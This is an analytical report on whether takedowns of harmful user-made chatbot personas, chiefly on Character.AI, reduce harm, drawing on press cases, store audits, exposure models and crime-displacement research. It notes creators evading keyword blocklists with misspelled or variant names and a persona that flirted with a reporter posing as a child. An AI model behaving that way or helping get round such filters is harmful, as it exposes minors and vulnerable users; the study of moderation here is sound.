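# Removing harmful user-made AI personas: what research on bans and repeat offending predicts

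## How user-made chatbot personas are built and policed

A chatbot persona is a character that a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, plays in conversation. On some platforms, anyone with an account can describe a character in a few lines, such as a detective or a dead philosopher, and publish it for strangers to talk to. The person who writes a persona is its creator, and a platform where people publish, find or chat with personas is a host. The largest hosts carry millions of personas, most of them harmless. When a host finds a harmful one, it usually responds with a takedown, which removes that persona but leaves the creator's account open.

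Similar personas keep appearing after takedowns, but no published study appears to have directly measured whether takedowns reduce the harm or only move it elsewhere. The closest evidence concerns removed posts, banned users and banned communities on ordinary social media. How far it applies to personas depends on what a persona is and how people use it. Researchers have mostly studied one host, Character.AI, which has been in bankruptcy since October 2026, as the company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

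### From a form to a conversation

*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who loved the Victorian period and couldn't find a good persona for it. Character.AI's creation form requires only a name and a greeting, but a creator who wanted to talk to a Victorian stationmaster might fill in more of it, with something like this.

| Field | Limit, in letters and spaces | Invented example |
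|---|---|---|
| Name (required) | 20 | Stationmaster Pell |
| Tagline | 50 | Runs a country railway station in 1884 |
| Description | 500 | Proud of his clock, strict about luggage, kind to lost travellers |
| Greeting (required) | 4,096 | "Mind the step. The 9.40 is late and the kettle is on." |
| Definition | 32,000 | The timetable, the porters' names, samples of how he talks |
| Picture | – | A man with a pocket watch |
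| Visibility | – | Public |

The text, name and picture together make up the persona definition, and anyone who copies them has copied the persona. (Character.AI also uses the word "Definition" for one box on the form, which this report calls the Definition field.) The creator writes no code. *Character Book*, the company's guide for creators, says that making an interesting persona in the form's quick mode takes less than a minute.

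The visibility setting controls who can find Pell. Public is the default. Anyone with the link can open an unlisted persona, but it doesn't appear in the site's search. Only the creator can use a private one. Caveduck, another host, offers the same three choices and lets creators earn money from public personas. Character.AI has a separate tick-box that keeps the Definition field private while the persona stays public.

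When a visitor opens the chat, Pell's greeting is already on the screen. The visitor types a reply, the host feeds the creator's text and the conversation so far to its language model, and the model writes Pell's next line. Kieserman and colleagues tested which parts of the form reach the model. They made 40 copies of one persona and stated its age, 21, in only one field of each. Ten copies had it in the tagline, ten in the description, ten in the greeting and ten in the Definition field. When they asked each copy its age, 39 answered correctly and one refused. In another 50 copies, they put conflicting ages in different fields. No field consistently determined the answer, and the model was more likely to give an age that appeared nowhere on the form when there were more contradictions.

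So text in any of those boxes can steer the persona, and a moderator who reads only the name and tagline can miss it. Hosts differ in which boxes they send to the model. Storychat displays its two biography fields to users but never includes them in the model's input.

The creator's text is also only part of what shapes a reply. *Character Book* lists three other influences: users' ratings of earlier conversations, what the visitor has written about themselves in their profile, and the current conversation. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a longer persona leaves less room for the conversation. In an example from the documentation for SillyTavern, a program for chatting with personas, a 1,000-token persona uses up about half the capacity of a model that can hold 2,048 tokens (word fragments). Two people who chat with Pell will therefore have different conversations,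 and nobody can read either one in advance.

How much a persona's definition affects the chatbot's behavior is still partly unclear. Kieserman and colleagues studied what creators wrote, not what the model then did with it, and they say nobody knows whether a violent description always produces a violent chatbot. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* reports an average unsafe reply rate of 65.1% on such platforms, against 17.7% for baseline models, which suggests a problem with the platforms generally. But the rate also varied considerably between personas and correlated with features such as the character's personality and demographics, which is some evidence that the definition matters. Deleting a persona should therefore remove some of the risk, but not the part that comes from the underlying model.

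### What three million personas look like

*A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) was the first large-scale study of the site's personas. The study's crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves what it finds, started with the users whose personas appeared on the homepage. It recorded whom those users followed, then visited those accounts and did the same, until it had visited more than two thirds of the accounts it had found. It took up to five personas at random from each account. Between 11 July 2024 and 15 January 2025, it collected data on 1,266,245 users and 3,023,955 personas.

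This is a snowball sample, so accounts that nobody follows are hard to reach. Lee and Joseph acknowledge that it may contain too many popular or very active creators. But the limit of five personas per creator means that the busiest creators' personas are underrepresented. The ten most-followed creators had each made between 100 and 700 personas, so the crawler can have collected at most one in twenty of theirs. The study also lost nearly all of 193,570 personas to a bug, because their long greetings kept the crawler from reading other fields. Private personas are missing too, as they would be from any study of public pages.

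Only 33% of the personas the crawler collected had a long description (the 500-letter box), and only 4% had anything in the Definition field. The second figure is probably too low, because a crawler presumably couldn't tell a hidden Definition from an empty one, and because the bug removed personas whose creators had written at length. Even after a generous correction, a great many personas would consist of little more than a name, a picture and an opening line, so deleting one would destroy only about a minute's work.

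Use was extremely uneven. The median persona had 373 interactions and one like, while the most popular had 457 million interactions. Roughly 48,000 personas, or 1.6% of the total, accounted for over 80% of all interactions.

This matters because harmful personas can be measured by their number or by exposure, meaning how much people chat with them. A host could delete thousands of rarely used personas and barely change exposure, or delete a single popular one and change it a lot. Lee and Joseph did not sort personas into harmful and harmless, so their data can't show whether harmful personas are used as unevenly as the rest.

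The site's interaction counter is also a somewhat unclear measure. Lee and Joseph treat it as a count of separate chats, whereas Kieserman and colleagues treat it as a count of messages exchanged. If it counts messages, a few devoted users could produce a large total. Either way, the counter only goes up, so older personas have had more time to collect interactions than newer ones.

Kieserman and colleagues ran a later, larger crawl from April to August 2025, starting from Character.AI's own index of personas instead of its homepage. They collected 5,761,412 personas by 337,863 creators, about 17 per creator. The typical persona was again obscure, with a median of 733 interactions. Personas from the index, which Character.AI had selected, had a median above 20,000, while those found only on creators' pages had a median of 469.

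Lee and Joseph analysed the greetings of the 2,135,118 personas that opened with more than a few words of English. By their strictest test, 25.5% came from an existing fictional world or celebrity following, and by their loosest, over half did. Anime and video games were the main sources. Common plots included school crushes, arranged marriages and inattentive boyfriends. Lee and Joseph judge the great majority of this content to be fairly benign fan fiction, though they saw only the greetings, not the chats.

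Ordinary users make personas too. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) studied 4,172 users of Character.AI's official Discord server, a chat space for enthusiasts, and found that 59% of the most engaged users made their own characters. Half of that group were between 13 and 17. Enthusiasts are not typical users, but the median account in Lee and Joseph's crawl had made two personas.

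### Harmful personas and the points where a host can act

The most serious kind of harmful persona presents a child sexually or plays someone who abuses children. Kieserman and colleagues doubt that Character.AI's enforcement deals well with characters who are only implied to be children. Other personas encourage self-harm or eating disorders, or glorify mass killers and extremist movements. A 2025 survey by the network-analysis company Graphika focused on these and on sexualised minors. Some personas imitate real people. Nolan (2025), in *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son’s suicide*, reported on personas of dead teenagers, and Internet Matters, an online-safety organisation, found personas of Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell. Lee and Joseph worry about personas that claim to be therapists. Personas that play violent or abusive partners are the hardest to classify.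 Kieserman and colleagues found violent or abusive themes in 22% of the most popular personas and 12% of a random sample, but much of this material is standard in romance novels, so a host that deleted all of it would also remove ordinary romance fiction.

A host can intervene in roughly six ways. It can filter what creators submit, respond to users' reports, delete the persona, ban the creator's account, rank the persona lower in search results or exclude it, and filter the model's replies.

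Filtering at creation is the only one of these measures that acts before anyone has chatted with the persona. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that Character.AI's form rejects some slurs and profanity by keyword. They also found a published persona whose description explicitly called it a child abuser, so the filter was patchy at best. Character.AI described its filtering in March 2025, after lawyers for Megan Garcia, who was suing the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, found several personas with his name and picture. It told Nolan that users create "hundreds of thousands of new Characters" every day, and that it was constantly adding to a blocklist of terms the form should refuse, to stop personas of this type from being created.

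Even at the lowest reading, 200,000 new personas a day, creators would match Lee and Joseph's entire collection in about fifteen days, and a team giving each new persona one minute would need more than 400 people working eight-hour shifts. The figure may well include private personas or ones that creators soon abandon, because Kieserman and colleagues cite a total of only 18 million on the site, which is three months' output at that rate. But even a tenth of it would be too much for careful human reading, which explains the appeal of a blocklist. A blocklist, however, catches only words its compilers have already thought of. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* describes a model that could supplement it by predicting from a persona's features whether it will be among the less safe ones. The model reached an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean that it caught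 every less safe persona and raised no false alarms. That is good enough to decide which personas a human should look at first, but probably not good enough to delete them unsupervised.

Once a harmful persona is public, the host has to find it before it can remove it. Character.AI told Nolan that its staff moderate both proactively and in response to reports, and its guidelines, in a copy kept by ConductAtlas, commit it to a mix of automated moderation and human review. Kieserman and colleagues reported the persona that had got past the keyword filter, which was not a borderline case, and it was still there several months later. One report can't establish a failure rate.

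Deleting a persona can leave traces of it in the app. When Nolan looked for the personas imitating Garcia's son, three were gone. A fourth still appeared with his picture but returned an error when anyone tried to chat with it.

Banning a persona's creator is a separate step from removing the persona, and it may leave the persona working. Kieserman and colleagues examined 50 public personas that were missing from their creators' pages and found that 37 still worked although the creator's page had become inaccessible. They don't know why the pages were gone, and some creators may have closed their own accounts. The finding suggests that an account on Character.AI could disappear without its personas, in which case a host that bans someone also has to remove the personas separately.

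A host can take the milder step of leaving a persona in place but making it hard to come across through search and recommendations, much as a creator does by choosing "unlisted". Because use is so concentrated, the homepage and the top search results may affect exposure more than the total number of personas does, though neither crawl measured how visitors found the personas they chatted with. Hosts can also restrict access by age. Caveduck has creators mark adult personas and shows them only to verified adults.

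The last check happens during the conversation itself. According to Candid.Technology's *Character AI rolls out content filtering parental controls and more*, Character.AI runs classifiers (programs that sort text into allowed and forbidden) over the model's replies and blocks some of what users type. These checks apply to every persona, including harmful ones that nobody has found yet. However, they miss the greeting that opens each chat, because the persona's creator writes it and a filter on the model's replies doesn't cover it. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s on 25 November 2025, but Internet Matters found that they could still read the greetings of personas they couldn't talk to, and that some of these were disturbing.

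## Survived, re-uploaded or replaced: why removed personas seem to return

Suppose a host deletes a persona of a mass killer, and a year later a reporter finds a persona of the same man on the site. The deleted persona seems to have returned, and there are three possible explanations. The host may have missed this one when it deleted the other (survival). Someone may have published the deleted persona again, exactly or with changes (re-upload). Or a different creator, who may never have seen the deleted persona, may have written one about the same man (replacement).

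Each of these problems has its own remedy. Software that compares new personas with deleted ones can catch a copy, but it can't catch a persona that the host never deleted, and it will probably miss one that a stranger wrote from scratch. Banning a creator may stop that person from re-uploading, at least for a while, but it doesn't affect other people who had the same idea.

| | What a reporter would find | What the host could do |
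|---|---|---|
| Survival | A persona older than the takedown | Look for similar personas whenever it deletes one, starting with the same creator's |
| Re-upload | A newer persona with the deleted one's text or picture | Compare new personas with deleted ones, and make it harder for banned creators to return |
| Replacement | A newer persona that someone else wrote independently | Block the subject on the creation form, or limit how many people such personas reach |

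After a persona is removed, its creator might also write a completely new one on the same subject. This is recidivism, and the obvious response is to sanction the account.

Most of the documented cases are ambiguous because news reports rarely include the details needed to tell whether a persona survived, was re-uploaded or was replaced. Those details are the persona's link, text and creator's name, which a reporter could save and easily compare with whatever turned up later. Reporters have a good reason to leave out the links, which would lead readers straight to the harmful personas.

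### School shooters

In October 2024, Gazetteer SF's *Chatbot service Character.ai takes down school shooting, ‘Diddy party’ simulators* reported at least sixteen personas of Adam Lanza, who killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, and twenty of Salvador Ramos, who attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas. After Gazetteer SF inquired, Character.AI took down simulations of the Sandy Hook shooting and personas of several notorious people. Its statement doesn't make clear whether all 36 personas of the two killers were removed.

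Two months later, the technology news site Futurism found simulations of Sandy Hook on the platform again. *A Google-Backed AI Startup Is Hosting Chatbots Modeled After Real-Life School Shooters* (2024) also described a creator with more than 20 public personas, nearly all of young murderers. Five were of Lanza, and the most popular of those had over 27,000 chats. Futurism flagged three of the five in an email to Character.AI, which deactivated those three but left online the other two, the creator's account and its personas of other killers.

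This is among the clearest cases of survival the press has documented, because Futurism knew of all five personas before the takedown and checked them again afterwards. The two that remained were on the same creator's page as the three the company had just removed, so finding them required no sophisticated detection.

Reports from the following weeks seem to conflict. Forbes' *Character.AI Faces Scrutiny Over School Shooter Chatbots* (2025) said in January that the company had removed the personas. In February, Futurism's *Character.AI Says It’s Made Huge Changes to Protect Underage Users* (2025) reported that many were still active, and that Character.AI had recommended one by email to an account registered to a 14-year-old. Both reports could be accurate if Forbes meant only the personas that Futurism had flagged.

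Futurism looked again in March 2026, after CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate published a test of how chatbots answer people planning violence. With a quick keyword search, Futurism found personas of Lanza, the two Columbine killers, Elliot Rodger (who killed six people in California in 2014) and seven other attackers. One account had 24 personas of mass killers, with the killers' names and pictures.

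Futurism doesn't say whether this was the account that Character.AI had declined to suspend in 2024, which had a similar number of personas and a similar theme. If it was, most of the 24 could be survivals, and suspending the account and removing its personas fifteen months earlier might have prevented much of what Futurism found. If it was a different account, at least two people had independently built large collections of killer personas, and suspending one of them would not have affected the other.

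At least one of the personas found in March 2026 must have been new. It portrayed Rickard Andersson, who attacked an adult education centre in Sweden in February 2025, two months after Futurism's first report. So creators were still adding personas of killers after the first round of deletions. Nobody had deleted an earlier Andersson persona, so this one counts as a replacement only if the subject is defined broadly, as "school shooters" for example. A host that blocks the names of known killers will always lag behind new attacks, because it can't block a name before the attack.

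Rodger's case is less clear. Gazetteer SF couldn't find a persona of him on the site in October 2024, but by December one was on the page of the creator with the five Lanza personas. Someone may have published it in between, or it may have been there throughout while Character.AI kept his name out of search results. There were at least sixteen Lanza personas before Futurism sent an email, so any found in 2026 need not be re-uploads.

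### Jeffrey Epstein

Personas of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein have come up in at least four rounds of reporting. Character.AI removed some in October 2024, after an inquiry from Gazetteer SF. A year later the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ), a non-profit newsroom in London, found one called "Bestie Epstein", which kept flirting with a reporter who had told it she was a child. It had logged more than 3,000 conversations, according to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Character.AI removed it along with the others TBIJ had flagged, and TBIJ expressed relief in *A Jeffrey Epstein chatbot flirting with children* that nobody else vulnerable could now encounter it "and his ilk".

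Other Epstein personas were online within four months. In February, RadarOnline's *How Internet is Being Filled With Vile Chatbots* (2026), drawing on the newspaper Metro, described about 20 of them. The company's head of trust and safety told Metro that it would remove the ones the paper had shared. More were online in March, according to a report from the 13th of that month summarised in AInauten News' *Character.AI Is Hosting Epstein Island Roleplays Scenarios and Ghislaine Maxwell Bots* (2026). Barrientos's *Character.AI Hosts Jeffrey Epstein Island Roleplay RPG Scenarios* lists hundreds of interactions for a persona under Epstein's plain name, 7,000 for a role-play set on his island, and nearly 10,000 for a persona of his accomplice Ghislaine Maxwell.

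Barrientos calls the personas that TBIJ flagged in October 2025 "identical" to these, which would make them re-uploads, but doesn't compare their texts, pictures or creators. Neither Barrientos nor RadarOnline lists a persona called "Bestie Epstein". The interaction counts don't help much either. A persona with a few hundred interactions could as easily be old and little used as new, since the median persona in Lee and Joseph's crawl had only 373.

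Some of the February personas had altered spellings of Epstein's name, which is a better clue. People have little reason to misspell a famous name unless they expect a filter to reject the correct spelling, so these creators probably published after Character.AI had begun blocking the name, or at least believed that it had. Those personas are therefore less likely to have survived from before the block. They could still be either re-uploads or replacements, since a returning creator and a newcomer would meet the same filter. The persona under the plain name in March suggests that the filter either didn't cover the name or didn't apply to existing personas.

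### Dead children

Character.AI's personas of dead children show a different pattern. In October 2024 the family of Jennifer Crecente, whom an ex-boyfriend had murdered in 2006, discovered a persona of her. Character.AI deleted it, and Gazetteer SF cites a report that the company also suspended its creator. The company did not suspend the creator of the Lanza personas two months later. That autumn the BBC also found personas of two British teenagers, Molly Russell, who died by suicide at 14, and Brianna Ghey, who was murdered. According to CARE's *AI chatbot was impersonating dead teens* (2024), the company said it deleted them once it became aware of them. In December Futurism found personas of children killed at Sandy Hook and other schools, including a persona of a six-year-old that had nearly 16,000 chats.

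Then, in March 2025, at least four personas of Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, surfaced. Futurism's Harrison Dupré reports in *Google-Backed Chatbot Platform Caught Hosting AI Impersonations of 14-Year-Old User* that each came from a different user. One creator called theirs a tribute, while others openly mocked him. The company deleted the personas soon after Harrison Dupré sent it the links.

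The four creators are good evidence that several people can have the same harmful idea at about the same time. One person could have held more than one of the accounts, though the difference in tone counts slightly against that. Banning any one creator would have left the other three personas up. But nobody has shown that any of the four personas appeared after the company had removed another, so the case shows only that the conditions for replacement after a takedown existed.

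These reports also don't document the return of any particular child's persona. In an October 2025 article, Nolan revisits the Russell, Ghey and Setzer cases and mentions no reappearance, but doesn't say that anyone had searched again. The personas in each new report mostly portrayed different children. Those TBIJ found in October 2025 included Anne Frank and Madeleine McCann. A host can add each name to a blocklist once a persona has been reported, but the families of the next children would still have to find the personas first. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, calls the company's approach to safety "deeply reactive", and the sequence of cases supports that.

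In most of these cases, the company acted on personas that a journalist, a lawyer or a relative had pointed out. Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, found something similar when it assessed Character.AI. The company had removed the companions named in a press article, but others like them weren't hard to find. A harmful persona that nobody had complained about would then normally survive.

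### Removals for copyright

Copyright cases could in theory turn out differently. A reporter usually flags a few personas, whereas a film studio objects to every use of its characters and has lawyers who can check whether the host has complied.

Late in 2024, Character.AI users noticed that their Harry Potter personas had vanished. Harrison Dupré found in *Character.AI Confirms Mass Deletion of Fandom Characters, Says They’re Not Coming Back* that personas from *Game of Thrones*, the DC superhero films and *Looney Tunes* had gone too. Warner Bros. Discovery held the film rights to all of them, and some had millions of chats. Character.AI confirmed that it had removed a group of characters and said it would add them to its blocklists, but it wouldn't say whether Warner had asked for this.

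The removal was large but incomplete. Most personas under a character's usual name had disappeared, but some with a fuller or slightly different version of the name still worked. It looks as if personas were deleted by name, and those whose names didn't match were missed. Harrison Dupré also mentions users finding workarounds, so some of the personas may have been created after the deletion. If so, their return within days would be one of the fastest documented, but the article doesn't establish whether the creators were republishing deleted personas or writing their own.

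Disney's objection is better documented. It sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter in September 2025, accusing the company of copyright infringement. Reports differ on what the company did next. Several of the headlines collected in OECD's *Disney Forces Character.AI to Remove Infringing Chatbots After Reports of Harm* say that it removed the characters from its platform. Tech Times UK's *Disney Wanted Its Characters Gone From Character.AI* (2026) says that it removed them from its search results. A persona missing from search might still work for anyone who had the link or an old chat with it. If a reporter later found such a persona, it would seem to have returned, although the company had never deleted it.

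It is unknown whether many of the Warner and Disney personas came back. Harrison Dupré wrote within days of the Warner deletions, and the OECD's collection of articles on Disney covers only 30 September to 2 October 2025, so both are too early to show a return. A year later Disney offered $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of the bankrupt company's intellectual property. Tech Times UK and Knapp (2026), in *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets*, mention the letter in their reports on the bid, but neither reports a new search for the characters. These cases therefore can't yet show that rights holders get more lasting results than grieving families do.

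### Audits of OpenAI's custom GPTs

Researchers have more systematically studied a comparable marketplace, OpenAI's GPT Store, where users publish versions of ChatGPT with their own name, description and instructions, called custom GPTs. OpenAI uses both automated and human review, so studies of the store might show how many rule-breaking chatbots get past a host's checks.

The most detailed recent audit covers medical custom GPTs. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, searched the store for 171 medical keywords over three days in January 2026 and found 9,245 custom GPTs, of which 6,233 remained after they removed irrelevant ones by hand. They examined 1,500 of these: the 1,000 with the most conversations, the 250 with the fewest, and 250 chosen at random from the middle. An automated pipeline built on a language model scored each one's name, description and other public text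 against OpenAI's usage policies. The share that exceeded the threshold for non-compliance was 54.3% in the most popular group, 48.0% in the middle group and 33.6% in the least popular group.

If these figures are right, about half of the sampled GPTs were breaking OpenAI's rules while publicly available, but I am cautious about that reading.

The threshold came from a clustering method, which divides scores into groups whether or not the higher group has broken any rule. A different way of setting the threshold could have given a very different percentage.

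A more basic problem is that an audit of published GPTs covers only those that OpenAI let through. Working out what share of rule-breaking GPTs passes review would also require the number OpenAI rejected, which the audit doesn't have. The older studies also show that prohibited material was available without giving the rate at which it passed review. Ogundoyin and colleagues cite a system called GPTracker that flagged over 2,000 violations in the store. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) covered 119,274 custom GPTs and found several add-ons that collected passwords or other sensitive data, which OpenAI prohibits. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found that a simple search brought up romantic companions, which are also against the rules.

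*Do No Harm?* found that a single creator had published 690 of the 6,233 medical GPTs, or 11%, and that the top 20 creators had published 26%. If harmful personas were similarly concentrated, checking the rest of a creator's work after each takedown would find many more of them. The 24 killer personas on one Character.AI account fit this pattern, but the four Setzer personas, each made by a different user, don't.

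*On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) did follow chatbots over time, collecting 786,036 apps from six stores, including the GPT Store and Character.AI. Over five months 5,462 of them disappeared. The study attributes 132 of those removals, or about one in every 6,000 apps collected, to probable rule-breaking. If even one app in a hundred broke the rules, those 132 would be less than 2% of the offenders. The real share removed could be much higher, because some of the other 5,330 may have broken rules in ways the researchers couldn't see. Still, the figures are consistent with the press cases, in which survival seems common, and they are a reason not to assume that every vanished persona was taken down.

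### What a spot check can establish

Most of the evidence about Character.AI comes from spot checks, in which a reporter searches the site and describes what turns up. Spot checks are good evidence that a persona was available. Futurism found a persona of Lanza with an ordinary keyword search, which is enough to show that the company's filters had failed in that instance and that a teenager could have found the persona too.

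Press reports can't show how often the filters fail. TBIJ's *Children and chatbots* (2025) describes how its reporter came across "Bestie Epstein" while monitoring the site and then looked further. That is a sensible way to investigate, but it doesn't produce a representative sample. Reporters also see only what moderators have missed. For each of the 20 Epstein personas in February 2026, Character.AI might have blocked or deleted a hundred others, or none. The number of personas found also depends on how long someone looks and which search terms they try, so 20 Epstein personas in one article and 16 Lanza personas in another aren't evidence of a trend.

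Search results can mislead a reporter even about whether a persona is still available. The Setzer persona that Nolan came across was defunct, but a reporter who read only the search results would have counted it as live. A reporter could also count a persona as removed when the host has only hidden it from search.

Chat counts are a rough measure of exposure. Futurism's test account, registered to a 14-year-old, received a homepage recommendation for a persona of the Columbine killer Eric Harris with more than 157,400 chats. That is clearly more worrying than a persona with ten, but the count doesn't show how many people were involved, how old they were or what they talked about. Exposure also doesn't prove harm. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, notes that thousands of people have chatted with personas of killers but warns against overstating their role in real violence,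 since many users may just be curious.

The effect of a takedown is even harder to see. When Character.AI deleted three Lanza personas, their users might have given up, or they might have moved to the two that remained on the same page. Futurism later checked which personas existed but not what the earlier users had done, so its search can't show which happened.

Character.AI's internal records could presumably settle many of these questions, if they show who created each persona, when, and when the company deleted it, but the future of those records is uncertain. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported on 27 November, in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, that an investment firm had offered $10 million for the consumer app and its user data, including accounts and chat logs, and that 42 state attorneys general had moved to block the sale because of the risk to children's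 privacy.

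## Measuring whether a takedown reduces harm

If Character.AI announced that it had removed ten thousand harmful personas last year, a reader couldn't tell whether anyone was safer. A host can count the personas it has removed, the harmful ones still live, the chats people have with those live personas (exposure), or the people injured as a result. The goal is to prevent injuries, but they are the hardest to observe because a host sees the chats and not what happens to users afterwards. Exposure is usually the best substitute.

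Removals are the easiest thing to count, but they can rise while harm stays the same, either because hardly anyone used the deleted personas or because the platform deleted popular ones too late.

Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, measured how the timing of a removal affects the engagement it prevents. They followed the Facebook posts of 2,551 American news sources around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, found 10,811 that had disappeared, and estimated how many more likes, comments and shares each would have collected. In the weeks before the attack, the posts that disappeared had typically been up for at least 21 hours. Facebook posts get 90% of their engagement in the first 30 hours, so these removals prevented only about 21% of what the posts would have received. Six days after the attack, older posts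 began to disappear too. These 1,416 late removals would look like a burst of enforcement in a count of takedowns, but they prevented less than 1% of the engagement the posts would have received.

Goldstein and colleagues couldn't tell whether Facebook or the publisher had deleted a given post. A persona also probably holds people's interest longer than a news post does, so a late takedown should prevent more chats than these figures suggest.

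Even exposure can mislead if a host measures it in the wrong place. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied police action against websites that sell DDoS attacks, which knock a website or home connection offline by flooding it with traffic. In December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 such services, about half of those operating. Just over half of the 48 came back at new addresses, typically within a day, but these drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones had.

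By that measure the operation had worked, but the number of attacks, the actual harm, fell by only 20–40% and recovered within about six weeks. Attacks often dip around Christmas anyway, so the seizures may not have caused the whole drop. Two large services responsible for over half of self-reported attacks had survived, and Vu and colleagues attribute much of the recovery to new small services. The customers who stopped visiting the seized sites had not necessarily stopped buying attacks. For personas, the equivalent mistake would be to count how many people still chat with the deleted persona and its copies without checking what its former users are doing instead.

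### A simple model of one persona

Suppose a harmful persona draws *v* chats a day. The host removes it after *L* days, it returns *G* days later with a fraction *r* of its old audience, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle takes L + G days, and the persona is live for L of them, with v × r chats on each live day. Its long-run exposure is therefore

**chats per day = v × r × L / (L + G)**

The last part, L / (L + G), is the share of the time the persona is live. For example, if the host removes a hypothetical persona with 1,000 chats a day after 20 days and it returns after 5, it is live 80% of the time. Exposure is then 800 chats a day if its whole audience comes back (r = 1), and 240 if only 30% comes back (r = 0.3).

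In either case, a reporter who searched on a random day would have an 80% chance of finding the persona, so a spot check can't distinguish a policy that cut exposure by 20% from one that cut it by 76%.

| Invented example, starting from 1,000 chats a day | Takedowns a year | Share of time live | Chats a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host never removes the persona | 0 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Removal after 20 days, return after 5, full audience | 15 | 80% | 800 |
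| Removal after 20 days, return after 1, full audience | 17 | 95% | 952 |
| Removal after 20 days, return after 5, 30% of audience | 15 | 80% | 240 |
| Removal after 2 days, return after 5, full audience | 52 | 29% | 286 |

When the creator learns to re-upload the persona after one day instead of five, the host records more takedowns, but people also chat with it more. A transparency report that listed only removals would make this look like progress.

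The table also shows that a host can reduce exposure either by finding each copy faster or by making copies harder for the old audience to find. If the whole audience always returned, the host would have to remove each copy within about a day and a half to bring exposure down to 240.

This target is hard to meet because L includes the time before anyone notices the persona. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimated how long illegal posts stayed up on five platforms in 2024, using records the platforms file under EU law. The expected delay ranged from about 6 days on TikTok to 286 on YouTube. Platforms report that they usually act within a day of being notified, so much of the delay probably came before notification. A host's advertised response time may therefore cover only a small part of L.

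Truong and colleagues also simulated how illegal posts spread through a network of about 10,000 accounts. Removal reduced views by only about 60% when it took a day on average, and made almost no difference when it took about 46 days. These figures depend on how posts spread between followers, so they shouldn't be applied directly to personas.

A shorter L can go together with more new uploads. CREST's *How Telegram disruption impacts jihadist platform migration*, from a British centre for security research, compares two coordinated operations against jihadist channels on the messaging app Telegram. After the 2018 operation, supporters created 12 new channels, which lasted 302 days on average. After the 2019 operation, when the pressure continued, they created 105, which lasted 14 days. The later channels posted about twelve times as often while they were up, so their shorter lifetimes alone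 don't show that there was less material. But CREST reports a large and lasting drop in activity overall, so counting only new channels would wrongly suggest that the 2019 operation had backfired.

The least certain part of the formula is r. The formula assumes that the persona loses part of its audience once and then keeps the rest. If the invented persona lost 70% of its remaining audience at every takedown, it would have 300 chats per live day after its first return, 90 after its second and 27 after its third, and repeated deletion would nearly eliminate it. If the old users gradually found it again, r would rise back towards 1 the longer each copy stayed up. No published study appears to have measured r for personas, although a host could do so from its own logs.

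### When the chats move elsewhere

With r = 0.3, the invented persona loses 760 chats a day. A share *d* of those chats may move to another host, where each does *s* times as much harm as a chat on the original host. If the new host doesn't filter its model's replies, for instance, *s* might be 2.

**net reduction in harm = chats lost × (1 − d × s)**

If a quarter of the lost chats move (d = 0.25) and each does twice the harm (s = 2), the 190 chats a day that move do as much harm as 380 would have done before. Adding the 240 that remain gives 620, so total harm falls by 38%. The original host would still measure a 76% drop, because the chats that moved are on somebody else's servers.

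The gain disappears when d × s = 1, for example when half the lost chats move to a host where they are twice as harmful, or a quarter move to one where they are four times as harmful. Above 1, the takedown increases harm, and the more of the audience the original host drives away, the larger the increase. The audience size, the delays and r affect the size of the gain or loss but not the break-even point.

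Chats can also move to another persona on the same host, including a replacement made by a different creator. If that persona is about as harmful as the deleted one, s is about 1, and the takedown still reduces harm unless all the chats move.

### How often crime moves

Criminologists have studied a similar problem, which they call displacement, for decades. A police crackdown on one street might only push crime to the next. Crime can also move to another time, offenders can choose a different target, method or type of crime, and new offenders can replace the old ones.

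A takedown can also reduce harm from personas it didn't remove. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, use that phrase for an unexpected fall in crimes that a measure didn't target. They suggest that offenders may not know how far the measure reaches, or may decide that crime is no longer worth the trouble. On a chatbot host, the equivalent would be a creator of twenty murderer personas who deletes the other nineteen after one is taken down. The model above leaves out this effect, and including it would make takedowns look better.

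Several reviews have counted how often each effect occurs. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) examined situational crime prevention, which changes the circumstances that make a crime easy, for example by tightening security at cash machines. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) covered interventions in areas larger than the usual crime hot spots. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* collected studies of deterrence published up to March 2021. The most recent review, *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga, Schnell and Welsh, 2024), covered policing of problems such as vandalism and public drinking.

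| Review | What it counted | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerette and Bowers | 572 checks in 102 evaluations | 26% | 27% |
| *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* | 20 studies, pooled | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| CREST | Studies that looked for each effect | 38 of 69 (55%) | 30 of 33 (91%) |
| Braga and colleagues | 30 tests | 6 (20%), 3 of them mixed | 17 (57%), 3 of them mixed |

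CREST's 55% counts a study if any form of displacement turned up, which may be why it looks out of line. Guerette and Bowers counted each check separately, so a study that looked for displacement in five ways and found it in one would add only one positive result out of five. The 91% for diffusion probably overstates how often it happens, because researchers may be more likely to report on diffusion when they have already noticed it.

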